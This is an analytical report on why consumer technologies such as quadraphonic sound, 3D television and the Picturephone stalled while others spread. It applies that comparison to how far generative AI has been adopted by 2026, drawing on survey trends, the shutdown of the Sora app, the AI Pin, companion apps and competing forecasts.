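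| LaserDisc | x | x | x | | | | x | x | 5 |
| RCA videodisc | x | x | x | | | | x | x | 5 |
| Home videotex | x | x | x | x | | | x | x | 6 |
| MiniDisc | x | | x | | | | x | x | 4 |
| SACD and DVD-Audio | x | x | x | x | | | x | x | 6 |
| Satellite radio | x | x | x | | | | | | 3 |
| Digital 3D cinema | | x | | | x | | x | | 3 |
| Podcasts | | | | | | | | | 0 |
| E-readers | x | | x | | | | | x | 3 |
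| 3D television | x | x | | x | x | x | x | x | 7 |
| Google Glass | x | | | x | | x | x | x | 5 |
| Consumer virtual reality | x | | x | x | x | x | | | 5 |
| **Share of successes** | 6 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | |
| **Share of stalls** | 13 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 | |

Having to buy a new device doesn't distinguish stalled technologies from those that spread. Quadraphonic sound and DVD both required new equipment, and people bought DVD players anyway. The lack of a cheap trial doesn't distinguish them either, since anyone could sample 3D for a few dollars at the cinema or VR with a cardboard phone holder. Cheap trials can even hurt a technology, because people who try it may decide that once is enough.

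A surcharge was more common among stalled technologies, but stereo albums and compact discs, which spread, also cost more than the records they replaced. Rival formats were more common among stalled technologies too. One likely reason, described by Chandrasekaran and Tellis, is that even eager buyers may wait until they know which standard will win, and shops may also hold back. Yet video recorders spread while VHS and Betamax were competing. Either machine could tape the same television programmes, so the competition did not divide what owners could watch the way rival quadraphonic formats divided albums.

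Over half of the stalled technologies had little content available, compared with only one of the successful ones, HDTV. But this is partly a result of stalling, since producers make little content for a device that few people own. Vartanova and colleagues left out the availability of compatible products for the same reason.

None of the technologies that spread caused discomfort, but only three of the stalled ones did, and two of those were 3D film in the cinema and at home. Awkwardness is a weaker sign of stalling, since smart speakers spread even though many people worried about having a live microphone in the living room.

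Promotion driven by the suppliers' own needs was another candidate, but it doesn't separate the two groups because suppliers had such needs in both. Among the stalled cases, cinema owners needed a reason to buy digital projectors, and television makers needed a reason for people to replace fairly new sets. Among the successes, record companies welcomed the compact disc after several years of weak sales, and American broadcasters first took up HDTV partly to keep airwaves that the government might have given to two-way radio. Since every promoter has some motive, any score for this feature would depend on how much had been written about that motive.

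### Why 22 cases can't sort out the features

Eight yes-or-no features can combine in 256 ways, and ten can combine in 1,024, but the 22 technologies show only 16 combinations. Quadraphonic sound, videotex and the surround discs are marked the same on every feature, so we can't tell from them which of their six shared problems made them stall. The two videodiscs are also marked the same.

Some pairs of technologies match on these features but had opposite outcomes. Video recorders spread, while e-readers reversed. Music streaming spread, while podcasts were still niche after ten years, though only just. Any rule based on these features alone would therefore get at least two cases wrong.

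Chance could explain even the widest gaps, which are for thin content (14 percent of successes against 53 percent of stalls) and small gain (29 against 67 percent). If the marks for either feature were shuffled at random among the 22 technologies, a gap at least as wide in either direction would appear about one time in six. With eight features compared, there is a roughly even chance that at least one would show so unusual a gap even if none of them mattered. Changing one score can also change a gap considerably. Marking the compact disc as thin on content, because few titles were available at first, would shrink the gap for thin content from 39 to 25 points.

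The total number of marks separates the groups better than any single feature. Nine of the 15 stalls have five or more marks, and no success has more than four. Random shuffling would produce a gap this wide less than 2 percent of the time. Colour television has three marks and podcasts have none, and both had stalled at ten years but spread later.

That pattern would be more convincing if someone had assigned the marks before the outcomes were known. Knowing that the Picturephone failed and the DVD player spread makes it easier to find faults in the first and overlook them in the second. The cut-off of five was also chosen after looking at the results. Basing marks on opinions from the time reduces this bias somewhat. For example, HDTV spread but still has a mark for small gain, because the television historian Reitan had worried that sharper pictures were a lesser improvement than colour.

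Studying a single case closely doesn't necessarily identify the cause either. Farrell and Klemperer credit the fax machine's success to a common standard in the late 1970s. In passages collected in *quote dump for megamistakes*, Schnaars credits better machines and lower prices, which took sales to nearly 300,000 units in 1987. Both explanations are consistent with sales rising after the standard arrived, and the standard may itself have helped lower prices.

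### The contrasts that hold up best

Comparing technologies that were alike in most ways avoids part of this problem. The best pairs point to three differences, each with some support from earlier research or experiments.

The clearest distinguishing feature is whether a technology let people do something they wanted to do and couldn't already. Video recorders and videodisc players went on sale within a few years of each other, cost about the same and plugged into the same televisions, but only the recorder let people keep a programme and watch it later. Rogers called this kind of difference relative advantage, and it was one of the most consistent attributes in Tornatzky and Klein's review. Schnaars, who studied failed forecasts, similarly advised forecasters to ask whether a technology offers customers "any real benefits beyond the current technology", according to The Christian Science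 Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*.

DVD players spread even though they couldn't record either, so recording was not the only advantage that mattered. By 1997 people were used to renting and buying films, and the DVD gave them a better picture with no tape to rewind. It's harder to say in advance how large an advantage has to be. Smart speakers spread even though phones could already play music and set timers.

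A second difference is whether a technology burdens people only when they buy it or every time they use it. HDTV and 3D television both came in new sets, and both had little to watch at first. HDTV improved the picture with no effort from the viewer, whereas 3D required everyone in the room to put on glasses. Manufacturers shipped about 41 million 3D sets in 2012 alone, so many people who didn't watch in 3D already owned the equipment, and the price of a new set can't explain why they didn't use it.

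Virtual reality fits this pattern, since many people bought a headset and then stopped using it. Experiments on 3D film and headset sickness suggest that discomfort may have put them off, though the effort of getting ready may matter as much. Ease of use also carried weight in the 65-product test, but its rating overlapped with other ratings too much to settle the point. E-readers fit less well, because they were comfortable to use but still lost ground to phones and tablets that people already had with them.

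The third and least certain difference is whether the first buyers could use the product before anyone else bought one. The owner of a video recorder could tape that evening's programmes, but a Picturephone subscriber needed other subscribers. Quadraphonic listeners needed record companies to keep releasing albums for a small audience, the problem at the centre of Postrel's account. Such problems can take a long time to solve. *When Media Are New*, a book on how people adopt new media, still counts the video telephone as a new medium although it first reached the American market in the 1960s.

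A shortage of content may delay a technology without stopping it if a backer can fund content until sales grow. RCA made colour television sets and also owned NBC, so it was able to broadcast colour programmes for about a decade before sales of the sets took off. No company was in that position with quadraphonic records, and RCA abandoned them within a few years.

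## How widely is generative AI used, and is its use levelling off?

Generative AI has spread faster than colour television and podcasts, neither of which had reached a fifth of Americans ten years after launch. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first mass-market generative AI product, in November 2022, and well over a fifth of American adults used such tools within two years. By August 2026, 60.8 percent of people aged 18 to 64 did, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. ChatGPT will not have been out for ten years until 2032, however, and e-readers show that use of a popular technology can still fall. One warning sign in the tracker is that the share of workers who used generative AI for their jobs fell from 45.2 to 40.5 percent between May and August 2026.

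### A quarterly survey since 2024

The tracker draws on the Real-Time Population Survey, in which about 5,000 American adults answer questions online each quarter. A commercial survey company recruits them from its panel of about 15 million people, who earn a small payment for each survey (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*). It invites members so that the sample matches the population in age, education, income and other respects, and the researchers weight the answers to correct the remaining differences. Respondents read a short definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, then say whether they use it for their job and whether they use it outside work.

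The survey could overstate use if people who join online panels are keener on new software than average. However, its figures for ChatGPT were close to those from a survey that recruited people by postal address and included homes without internet access, so a large bias is unlikely. The survey also misses some use, because people may not notice AI features inside other software, so the researchers treat their figures as a lower bound.

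The table combines the tracker's figures for August 2026 with two data series by Bick, Blandin and Deming: *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

| Survey wave | Adults who use it for any purpose | Workers who use it for their job | Change at work (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% | |
| November 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −2.3 |
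| February 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% | +1.7 |
| May 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% | +2.3 |
| August 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% | +2.3 |
| November 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% | +3.4 |
| February 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% | +2.7 |
| May 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% | +1.8 |
| August 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% | −4.7 |

### Was the fall at work noise, a change of method or a stall?

The fall is larger than chance normally produces. About 3,500 workers answer each wave, and the typical random error in the change between two waves is

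√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With p₁ = 0.452, p₂ = 0.405 and n = 3,500, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the 4.7-point fall. Weighting makes survey figures noisier, but even if it doubled the variance, the standard error would be 1.7 points and chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large. The formula accounts only for chance in who answered, not for a change in the kind of people the survey company recruited that summer.

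A change of method could also produce a fall of this size. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) put use at work in August 2024 at 28 percent, but the researchers' current figure for that wave is 33.3 percent. Their estimate of overall use in late 2024 rose by a similar amount, from 39 percent in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) to 45 percent in the 2026 journal version. Revising every wave in the same way would change the level but not the trend, whereas a new weighting or screening rule that affected only the latest wave could look like a sudden fall in use.

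The tracker gives no reason for the drop. Brown (2026) wrote in December, in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, a newsletter on business technology, that he had found no explanation either. Figures for particular industries fluctuate too much to explain it. In Bick and colleagues' series, for example, use among construction workers fell from 51.4 to 43.5 percent between February and May 2026, while use among all workers rose.

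A real decline in AI use at work seems the least likely explanation. About three-quarters of working-age adults have jobs, so a fall of 4.7 points among workers equals about 3.5 points among all working-age adults. But overall use fell by only 1 point, which could be chance. If the fall at work were real, most of the people who stopped using AI there would have had to keep using it at home. Summer holidays don't explain the fall either, since use at work rose in August 2025.

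Slower growth is more plausible, because quarterly increases in use at work had already shrunk from 3.4 percentage points to 2.7 and then 1.8. The dip, at 10.4 percent below the peak, is deep enough to count as a saddle, but one quarter is far too short for it to qualify.

### Earlier reports of a plateau

Growth resumed after three earlier signs of a slowdown. The first was in the same survey, where use at work fell by 2.3 points in November 2024 and then rose for six waves in a row.

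Ramp, a payments company, uses card and bill payments from about 30,000 American companies to track the share that pay for an AI product. *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) reported in June 2025 that this share had stopped at 41 percent after about ten months of growth. The article linked the pause to frustration among companies and cited a finding that 42 percent of them had abandoned most of their generative AI pilot projects, up from 17 percent a year earlier. The share was still flat that autumn, but it had passed 50 percent by September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Many firms can therefore drop projects while the number of paying firms rises.

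The third scare involved the largest reported fall. According to Futurism, a Stanford economist's survey found that use at work fell from 46 percent in June 2025 to 37 percent in September, almost twice the fall of August 2026. In the Real-Time Population Survey, however, use at work rose in both August and November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports that the pollster Gallup found half of American employees using AI at work in February 2026, compared with nearly half the previous autumn.

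A single product can also level off while the whole category grows. In Ramp's data, the share of businesses paying OpenAI has been flat since late 2025, but business use overall kept growing, and Anthropic's share rose sharply in early 2026 and overtook OpenAI's.

The companies' own counts don't show use levelling off. ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users worldwide in December 2024, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. Alphabet, Google's owner, reported in October that the Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users. The two recent figures are hard to compare because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once that month. Adding them would also double-count people who use both products.

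These precedents are a good reason not to treat the August fall as a stall yet, but a weaker reason to expect growth to resume, because a real plateau would look the same in its first quarter.

### Why figures for one season run from 18 to 78 percent

Three American surveys put AI use at about 18, 41 and 78 percent at the end of 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, explains why they differ so much.

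The 18 percent comes from a Census Bureau survey that gets about 20,000 responses from businesses every two weeks. It counts every firm equally, and about 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees. The 78 percent comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which surveys senior executives and weights each firm by its number of employees. Firms with at least 250 employees are the most likely to use AI, and they employ 56 percent of workers despite making up only 0.9 percent of firms. The 41 percent is the share of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey who said they used generative AI themselves.

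These measures can differ widely even when all of them are accurate. Suppose an economy has 2,000 workers, with 10 at each of 99 small firms and 1,010 at one large firm. The large firm and 17 of the small ones use AI, and half of the workers at each of those firms use it themselves.

- Share of firms that use AI: 18 of 100, or 18 percent.
- Share of workers whose firm uses AI: 1,180 of 2,000, or 59 percent.
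- Share of workers who use AI: 590 of 2,000, or about 30 percent.

The wording of the question matters about as much as the weighting. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". By that measure, adoption rose 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, to just under 10 percent. The Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent. In manufacturing it more than doubled. If the two series are joined, the resulting boom comes mostly from the change in wording.

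Surveys of workers also disagree. Lin, of the Pew Research Center, reported that 21 percent of American workers did at least some of their work with AI in September 2025. A Federal Reserve household survey in October found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job (The Washington Times, 2026). Gallup, which counted anyone who used AI at work at least a few times a year, put the share of workers at nearly half (Fortune, 2026).

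| Survey, autumn 2025 | Who or what it counts | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms, each counted once | AI in any business function | 18% |
| Pew Research Center | Workers | At least some work done with AI | 21% |
| Federal Reserve household survey | Workers | Generative AI on the job | 25% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for the job | 41% |
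| Gallup | Workers | AI at least a few times a year | Nearly 50% |
| Atlanta Fed | Firms, weighted by employees | Large language models, the technology behind chatbots | 54% |
| Atlanta Fed | Firms, weighted by employees | AI of any kind | 78% |

The gap between 25 and 41 percent is the most troubling because the two surveys measured nearly the same thing a month apart. Part of the gap may come from differences in the panels and in how recent or regular the use had to be. The level of use at work in late 2025 is therefore uncertain by at least 15 points, even when based on careful surveys of workers.

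Trends within one survey are more reliable, as long as the question stays the same. The Census Bureau's figure under its new question was 18 percent in December 2025 and 20 percent in the first months of 2026, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. A longer supplement to the survey gave about 18 percent in April 2026, according to slides published by the National Academies. Firms expected the figure to reach about 22 percent by the autumn. Their expectations had been accurate in early 2025, but the spring figures point to slow growth at best.

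The British government's business survey for 2026 found that 32 percent of firms used AI, double the earlier 16 percent. This doesn't show that British firms are ahead of American ones, because the two governments run different surveys. The doubling is better evidence than the level, provided the survey question stayed the same.

Consumer surveys consistently show that use grew quickly through 2025. S&P Global (2025) found that the share of online American adults who used generative AI tools rose from 24 percent in early 2024 to 33 percent that autumn and 46 percent in late 2025.

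### Wide but shallow use

The number of people using generative AI at work has grown much faster than the time each user spends with it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues report that work users' average weekly time with the tools stayed flat from November 2024 to May 2026, while personal users' time rose slightly. In August 2026, the tools took up 5.3 percent of all work hours. If users worked as many hours as everyone else, they spent about 13 percent of their work time with AI, or roughly five hours of a 40-hour week. Workers estimated that the tools saved them time equal to 2.1 percent of all work hours.

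To find out what people used AI for, the researchers took the ten most important tasks in each respondent's occupation from a government-sponsored database. They asked which ones the respondent did and which they did with AI. Nearly 14,000 workers answered between August 2025 and May 2026.

| Share of workers who use generative AI | Occupations above this share | Tasks above this share |
|---|---|---|
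| 20% | More than 80% | More than 40% |
| 50% | About 40% | Less than 3% |
| 70% | About 16% | None |

Generative AI use was highest among computer and information research scientists, at 87.3 percent, and lowest among animal caretakers, at 5.3 percent. The most common task was reading documents for technical information, at 61.3 percent, and no one reported using it to drive trucks. Suitability for a job explains only part of the pattern. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) compares use with earlier predictions based on what AI can do. Use among medical secretaries and administrative assistants was 16.8 percent, against a predicted 61 percent, possibly because they handle sensitive records. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers used it about twice as much as predicted.

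Bick and colleagues expect people to use AI more intensively as they learn. Workers with at least six months' experience used AI for more of their tasks, and people whose jobs suited it were also more likely to use it outside work. But workers who found AI most useful may also have started earliest and kept going, which would produce some of the same pattern without any learning.

Average weekly hours could have stayed flat even if existing users were using AI more, because newcomers may use it less. Suppose 30 workers increase their use from five hours a week to six, while 15 newcomers start at three. The average for all 45 is still five hours. Only a survey that followed the same people could show whether this happened.

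Such a survey would also measure retention, the share of people who keep using a product after trying it. The nearest substitute is how often current users use it. In November 2025, 12 percent of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week, and 35.2 percent had used it at least once, according to Allen. That is about 29 percent and 86 percent of all work users, almost the same as a year earlier, so the newcomers of 2025 did not make the average user any less regular. This looks much healthier than virtual reality, where many buyers soon stopped using their headsets, but the comparison is biased in AI's favor because people who stop using a headset still count as owners, while people who give up AI no longer count as users.

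Hours may also be a poor measure of how much work AI does. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, classified samples of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The share in which users handed over a complete task with little back-and-forth rose from 27 percent in late 2024 and early 2025 to 39 percent in August 2025. Anthropic sells Claude, and its customers aren't typical of all AI users. Someone who delegates a whole report spends less time with the software than someone who asks it to fix a report paragraph by paragraph, so if delegation is spreading, hours per user could stay flat while AI does more work.

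### Comparison with the PC and the internet

Bick and colleagues copied their questions from a government survey that began asking about computers in October 1984, so the answers are unusually comparable. In 1984, 25 percent of American workers used a computer for their job, three years after the release of the IBM PC, which the researchers treat as the first mass-market personal computer. The first figure for generative AI use at work, from less than two years after ChatGPT's release, was 28 percent.

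In early versions of the paper, the researchers concluded that AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC. In the 2026 version they concluded that it had spread faster, probably mostly because they had revised the AI figures upward. Even in the first version, overall use of AI was nearly double that of the PC at a similar stage, because many more people used AI at home.

The result depends on the start date chosen for each technology. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, date the first mass-market PCs to 1977 instead of 1981. OpenAI had offered developers access to its earlier model GPT-3 since 2020, so ChatGPT wasn't the first generative AI on sale.

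| Technology and starting point | Time until a survey found at least a quarter of workers using it |
|---|---|
| PC, counted from 1977 | 7 years |
| PC, counted from the IBM PC in 1981 | 3 years |
| Generative AI, counted from GPT-3 in 2020 | About 4 years |
| Generative AI, counted from ChatGPT in 2022 | Less than 2 years |

AI is ahead in three of the four pairings of start dates, and behind only if AI is dated from GPT-3 and computers from the IBM PC. That pairing is unfair to AI, because GPT-3 was a tool for programmers, whereas the IBM PC was a finished product for offices. The 1984 question covered computers of any kind. Some of the 25 percent probably worked at terminals connected to larger machines, which offices had used before PCs, so the PC's own share was probably lower. Either technology could also have passed a quarter of workers before anyone surveyed them.

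The tracker now estimates that AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time PCs took. If PC adoption were counted from 1977, the fraction would be about a quarter.

The internet's starting date is harder to fix, since the network began in 1969 but most of the public came online after graphical web browsers appeared in 1993. Appel and colleagues say the internet took around five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two, but moving the starting date by a few years would change that ratio a lot. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares AI with household technologies going back to electricity and concludes that AI has spread faster than most of them.

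All these comparisons set a free service against things that people had to buy or install. A PC was expensive, and going online required a modem and a subscription, as Bick and colleagues point out. ChatGPT has a free version and runs on phones and computers that people already own. Its rapid adoption is therefore partly a result of the slow spread of the PC and the internet, and is better evidence of how easy AI is to try than of how much people will come to depend on it.

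## Does generative AI share the features of past stalls?

Chatbots differ from most of the technologies that stalled in more ways than being easy to try. Quadraphonic sound and the Picturephone each had six of the eight obstacles scored for the 22 past technologies, while a chat assistant such as ChatGPT has almost none. But generative AI also includes video apps, wearable gadgets and artificial companions, some of which look much more like the technologies that stalled.

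### Obstacles that chat assistants avoid

Generative AI has free versions that run on existing phones and computers, which removes three obstacles: the need for a new device, the surcharge and the lack of a cheap trial. This is only weak evidence that it will spread, because most of the technologies that spread needed a new device and offered no cheap trial. The closest matches among the 22 are music streaming and podcasts, the only two with no obstacles. Both eventually spread, though podcasts took more than ten years, and two cases are too few to settle much.

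Rival AI assistants all accept ordinary text and documents, so someone who picks a losing brand can switch and lose little, unlike buyers of quadraphonic records, who had to choose between formats such as SQ and CD-4. Switching may become harder. *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*, an article from Tencent's technology news desk (腾讯科技), points out that ChatGPT and Claude are adding connections to other software. Once people have linked an assistant to their email, calendar and work files, they will find it harder to leave. This could tie customers to one supplier, but it gives new users much less reason to wait than the quadraphonic format war did.

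Unlike the Picturephone, an AI assistant is useful even if no one else has one, since it can draft a letter on its own.

### Who pays for free answers?

Unlike RCA, which paid nothing when a customer replayed an album, an AI company pays for computing every time someone sends a request. It can therefore offer a free version only as long as it can afford to.

Subsidised prices are a more specific worry than heavy promotion, which past successes also had. With subsidies, current use shows demand only at a price that may not last. 腾讯科技 relays an estimate by the research company Sensor Tower that spending inside generative AI apps nearly tripled in 2025, to more than $5 billion, but that doesn't show whether the money covers the cost. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) argued that energy-hungry, unprofitable products were bound to be cut first as OpenAI prepared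 for a possible stock market listing.

### Errors and the work of checking

Users know that chatbots make mistakes. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which 54 percent of Italians had experienced errors from generative AI. Errors clearly don't stop everyone from using the tools, since most people who encounter them are users.

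They matter because checking is a burden at every use, like putting on 3D glasses. Suppose that a report takes 30 minutes to write by hand. With an assistant, the user spends 2 minutes on the request and 10 on checking, and one time in five has to discard the result and write the report by hand after all. The average time is

2 + 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 18 minutes

which saves 12 minutes. If checking takes 25 minutes, as it might for a legal document full of citations, the average is 33 minutes and the assistant is a waste of time. Cutting the error rate to one in fifty brings that down only to 27.6 minutes, because the user still has to check. More accurate software therefore helps much less in such jobs until people trust it enough to check less.

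### Stigma and bans

AI seems to carry more stigma in published work than in private help. According to *OpenAI's Sora Was Reportedly Losing Around $1 Million Per Day*, on the film-making site No Film School, OpenAI's video generator became synonymous with "AI slop", the usual insult for low-quality machine-made content. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 76 percent of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a picture, video or text was made by AI or a person.

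Better quality may not remove the objection to AI-generated media. The streaming service Deezer commissioned a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries in 2025, and 97 percent of them could not tell AI-generated songs from human ones. Even so, 80 percent wanted clear labels on AI music. If listeners can't hear a difference, they probably object to how the music was made. The drawbacks of 3D film, by contrast, were physical, so engineers could at least work on them.

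Some school districts have banned students from using generative AI, and governments have occasionally blocked a service outright, as Italy did with ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. Savoldi and colleagues cite a study that found Italian programmers' output dropped significantly during the block, then recovered once they found ways around it. School bans are easier to enforce in a classroom, but students can still use chatbots on their phones at home. There is little sign so far that bans on this scale limit the number of people who use chatbots.

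### Firms have to change before they gain

To get more than quicker emails from AI, a company has to decide who may use it, with which data, and who is responsible for mistakes. If chat assistants do level off at work, this obstacle is the most likely cause, and none of the 22 cases was scored for it. A family, by contrast, could start using a video recorder on the evening they bought it.

Bick and colleagues found signs of this in their survey of American workers. Published scores of how well AI suits each occupation explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in use, depending on the score. The researchers suggest that privacy rules and modest technical skills may hold back clerical staff. Workers with a lot of autonomy used AI more than predicted, and even people doing very similar jobs made different choices about using it. The nearest precedent is the office computer, which spread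 despite similar problems.

### Improvement after purchase and many uses

AI companies update their assistants on their own servers, so existing users get the new version without buying anything, whereas a quadraphonic decoder bought in 1974 never improved. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) lists more than 20 major announcements from a single day. Early adopters lose less on a flawed product if it improves, and someone who gave up on a chatbot in 2023 can return for free and find a far better one.

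The same arrangement lets a company make a product worse or withdraw it. In July 2026 OpenAI split ChatGPT into separate modes for chat, coding and work, then restored the earlier format after users complained that the change was complicated, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-стартапи та проєкти закриваються. Які продукти не змогли втриматися на ринку* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch reporting. Quadraphonic records still play in stereo after fifty years, whereas an online service stops working when its owner closes it.

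The other difference is that one assistant does many jobs. RCA's videodisc player did only one, so it had no other use to sustain demand when people preferred video recorders. If a person tries an assistant on ten tasks, and each has an independent 60 percent chance of disappointing, the chance that all ten disappoint is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. The real chance is higher because tasks aren't independent, and the same errors or price rise could spoil many of them at once, but having many uses still gives considerable protection. Savoldi and colleagues surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults and found that people used chatbots for a wide range of personal and professional activities, often in place of older ways of finding information. Respondents had volunteered and 80 percent were users, so the survey is better evidence of what users do than of how many Italians use AI.

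General AI assistants can do many tasks, which protects them but hurts narrower products. 腾讯科技 gives the example of Jasper, a start-up once valued at $1.5 billion, which sold AI-written marketing copy until ChatGPT could produce it too. OpenAI also closed its own Atlas browser after less than a year and moved the useful parts into ChatGPT. People may therefore keep using AI for a task after a narrow product closes, much as they kept reading e-books after they put away their e-readers.

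### AI video: the Sora app

OpenAI launched the Sora app on September 30, 2025. Users typed a description to get a short video with sound, which they shared in a feed like TikTok's. OpenAI said the new model might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video", meaning it could do for video what ChatGPT had done for text. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the app topped Apple's download chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

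Downloads of OpenAI's Sora app fell from a peak of 3.2 million in November to 1.2 million in January, according to estimates in Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. The app grew to about a million users, soon lost half of them, and cost around $1 million a day to run, according to Wall Street Journal figures relayed by The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. That is about $2 a day for each remaining user. Customers spent $540,000 through the app in December, its best month for revenue, which would cover about half a day of running costs.

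OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and the product was gone by April 26, according to OpenAI's updated *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for AI videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the deal ended before either company paid the other.

Downloads of Sora fell for two months before OpenAI gave up on it. The app was free to try and needed no new device, so the decline looks like the way curiosity about 3D films wore off after *Avatar*. The cost of computing explains why OpenAI closed the app instead of letting it shrink. Podcasts survived ten years as a niche partly because they were cheap to make and distribute. A company has little reason to keep running a niche app that loses $2 per user per day, particularly when it can use the same computers for coding tools that businesses pay for.

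It is still unclear whether AI video as a whole will stall. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* notes that Google and xAI continued with their AI video products. In October 2026, OpenAI was discussing a deal with a start-up that would adapt Sora for professional film-makers, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former head, Bill Peebles. The two companies had not agreed on terms. Google Glass also moved from consumers to workplaces, and Google eventually dropped the workplace version too.

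### Pins and pendants

Humane, a start-up led by former Apple engineers, began selling the AI Pin, a talking badge with a small projector, in April 2024 for $699 plus $24 a month. Fortune (2025) described it as "once hyped as a smartphone alternative". Humane expected to sell 100,000 and had sold about 10,000 by August, according to Tom's Guide's *The Humane AI Pin is officially dead*. For a while, customers were returning pins faster than others bought them. HP bought Humane's software, patents and most of its staff for $116 million, but not the pin itself. The pin lost almost all its functions after February 28, 2025.

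Friend is a pendant that listens to the wearer's day and comments on it. Its 2025 advertising campaign attracted "widespread mockery and vandalism", according to Wright (2026), in *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant*. The company relaunched the pendant in July 2026 with a speaker and raised the price from $129 to $249. The pendant keeps information about its owner for only 30 days unless the owner pays $9.99 a month, according to Popa (2026), in *Friend’s AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price*.

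A product that needs a new device can still succeed. Plaud sells small recorders that transcribe and summarise conversations. Siddiqui (2026), in *Forget basic transcriptions*, reports that Plaud has two million users and that the company projects sales of $500 million for 2026. Plaud does one tedious job that many people already wanted done, while Humane asked them to replace a phone that worked well. Video recorders and videodisc players differed in the same way.

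Meta has now entered this market with the Muse Charm, a pocket device for talking to its AI agent, Muse. It went on sale on December 1, 2026, at $299 with a year of free cellular service (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299*). It is a censored case because its outcome won't be known for years.

### Companions and music

Several companion apps, which offer conversation with an AI character, have closed after attracting large audiences. *AI这一年，倒下的APP们* (象先志, 2026), a Chinese business column, lists Maopaoya, with over 6 million downloads, and XEVA, with over 3 million. Both closed in November 2025. Others have kept an audience, such as the American app Character.AI, which had about 20 million monthly users in 2025.

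The column also cites an online "graveyard" of 1,895 discontinued AI tools. That number can't give a failure rate, because it includes mergers and name changes, and nobody has compared it with the number of tools that survived. Downloads of generative AI apps doubled to 3.8 billion in 2025, while many of these products were closing.

The supply of AI music far exceeds demand. Deezer reported in November 2025 that it received more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all new uploads. These tracks made up about 0.5 percent of streams, and Deezer judged up to 70 percent of those streams to be fraudulent. The number of uploads is therefore a misleading measure of demand, as the number of 3D screens was in 2016. However, streams measure only listening, and people may enjoy making a song for a friend's birthday more than hearing a stranger's song.

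### The same marks for new products

Scoring three of these products for the eight obstacles gives very different totals.

| Obstacle | Chat assistants | Sora app | Humane AI Pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New device | | | x |
| Surcharge | | | x |
| Rival formats | | | |
| Thin content | | | x |
| Discomfort | | | |
| Awkwardness | disputed | x | x |
| Small gain | | x | x |
| No cheap trial | | | x |
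| Total | 0 or 1 | 2 | 6 |

The pin matches quadraphonic sound and the Picturephone. Sora has fewer marks than any of the 15 stalled technologies except podcasts, yet it lasted less than seven months. The marks cover only what a product costs its users, and the cost that ended Sora fell on its supplier. Suppliers of chat assistants also bear that cost, but they have far more paying customers. Hindsight may also have increased the number of marks given to Sora and the pin.

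### Slow spread, a stall or a bad comparison?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects AI to succeed slowly, much as electricity and the internet changed most of the economy over decades. It distinguishes inventing a method from building products that use it, and both from the slower work of adapting habits and institutions. Factories, for example, gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned their buildings around many small motors.

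Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that fast adoption figures mislead because they count users without measuring how much each person uses the technology. They cited an estimate that generative AI assisted with 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The Harvard tracker's 5.3 percent for August 2026 is higher but still small, and Bick and colleagues' description of AI use at work as "widespread but shallow" fits the argument. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI will seem to have stalled when judged by its promoters' deadlines, as colour television would have after ten years. Their account fits private use less well, because people can use a chatbot at home without first reorganising their households.

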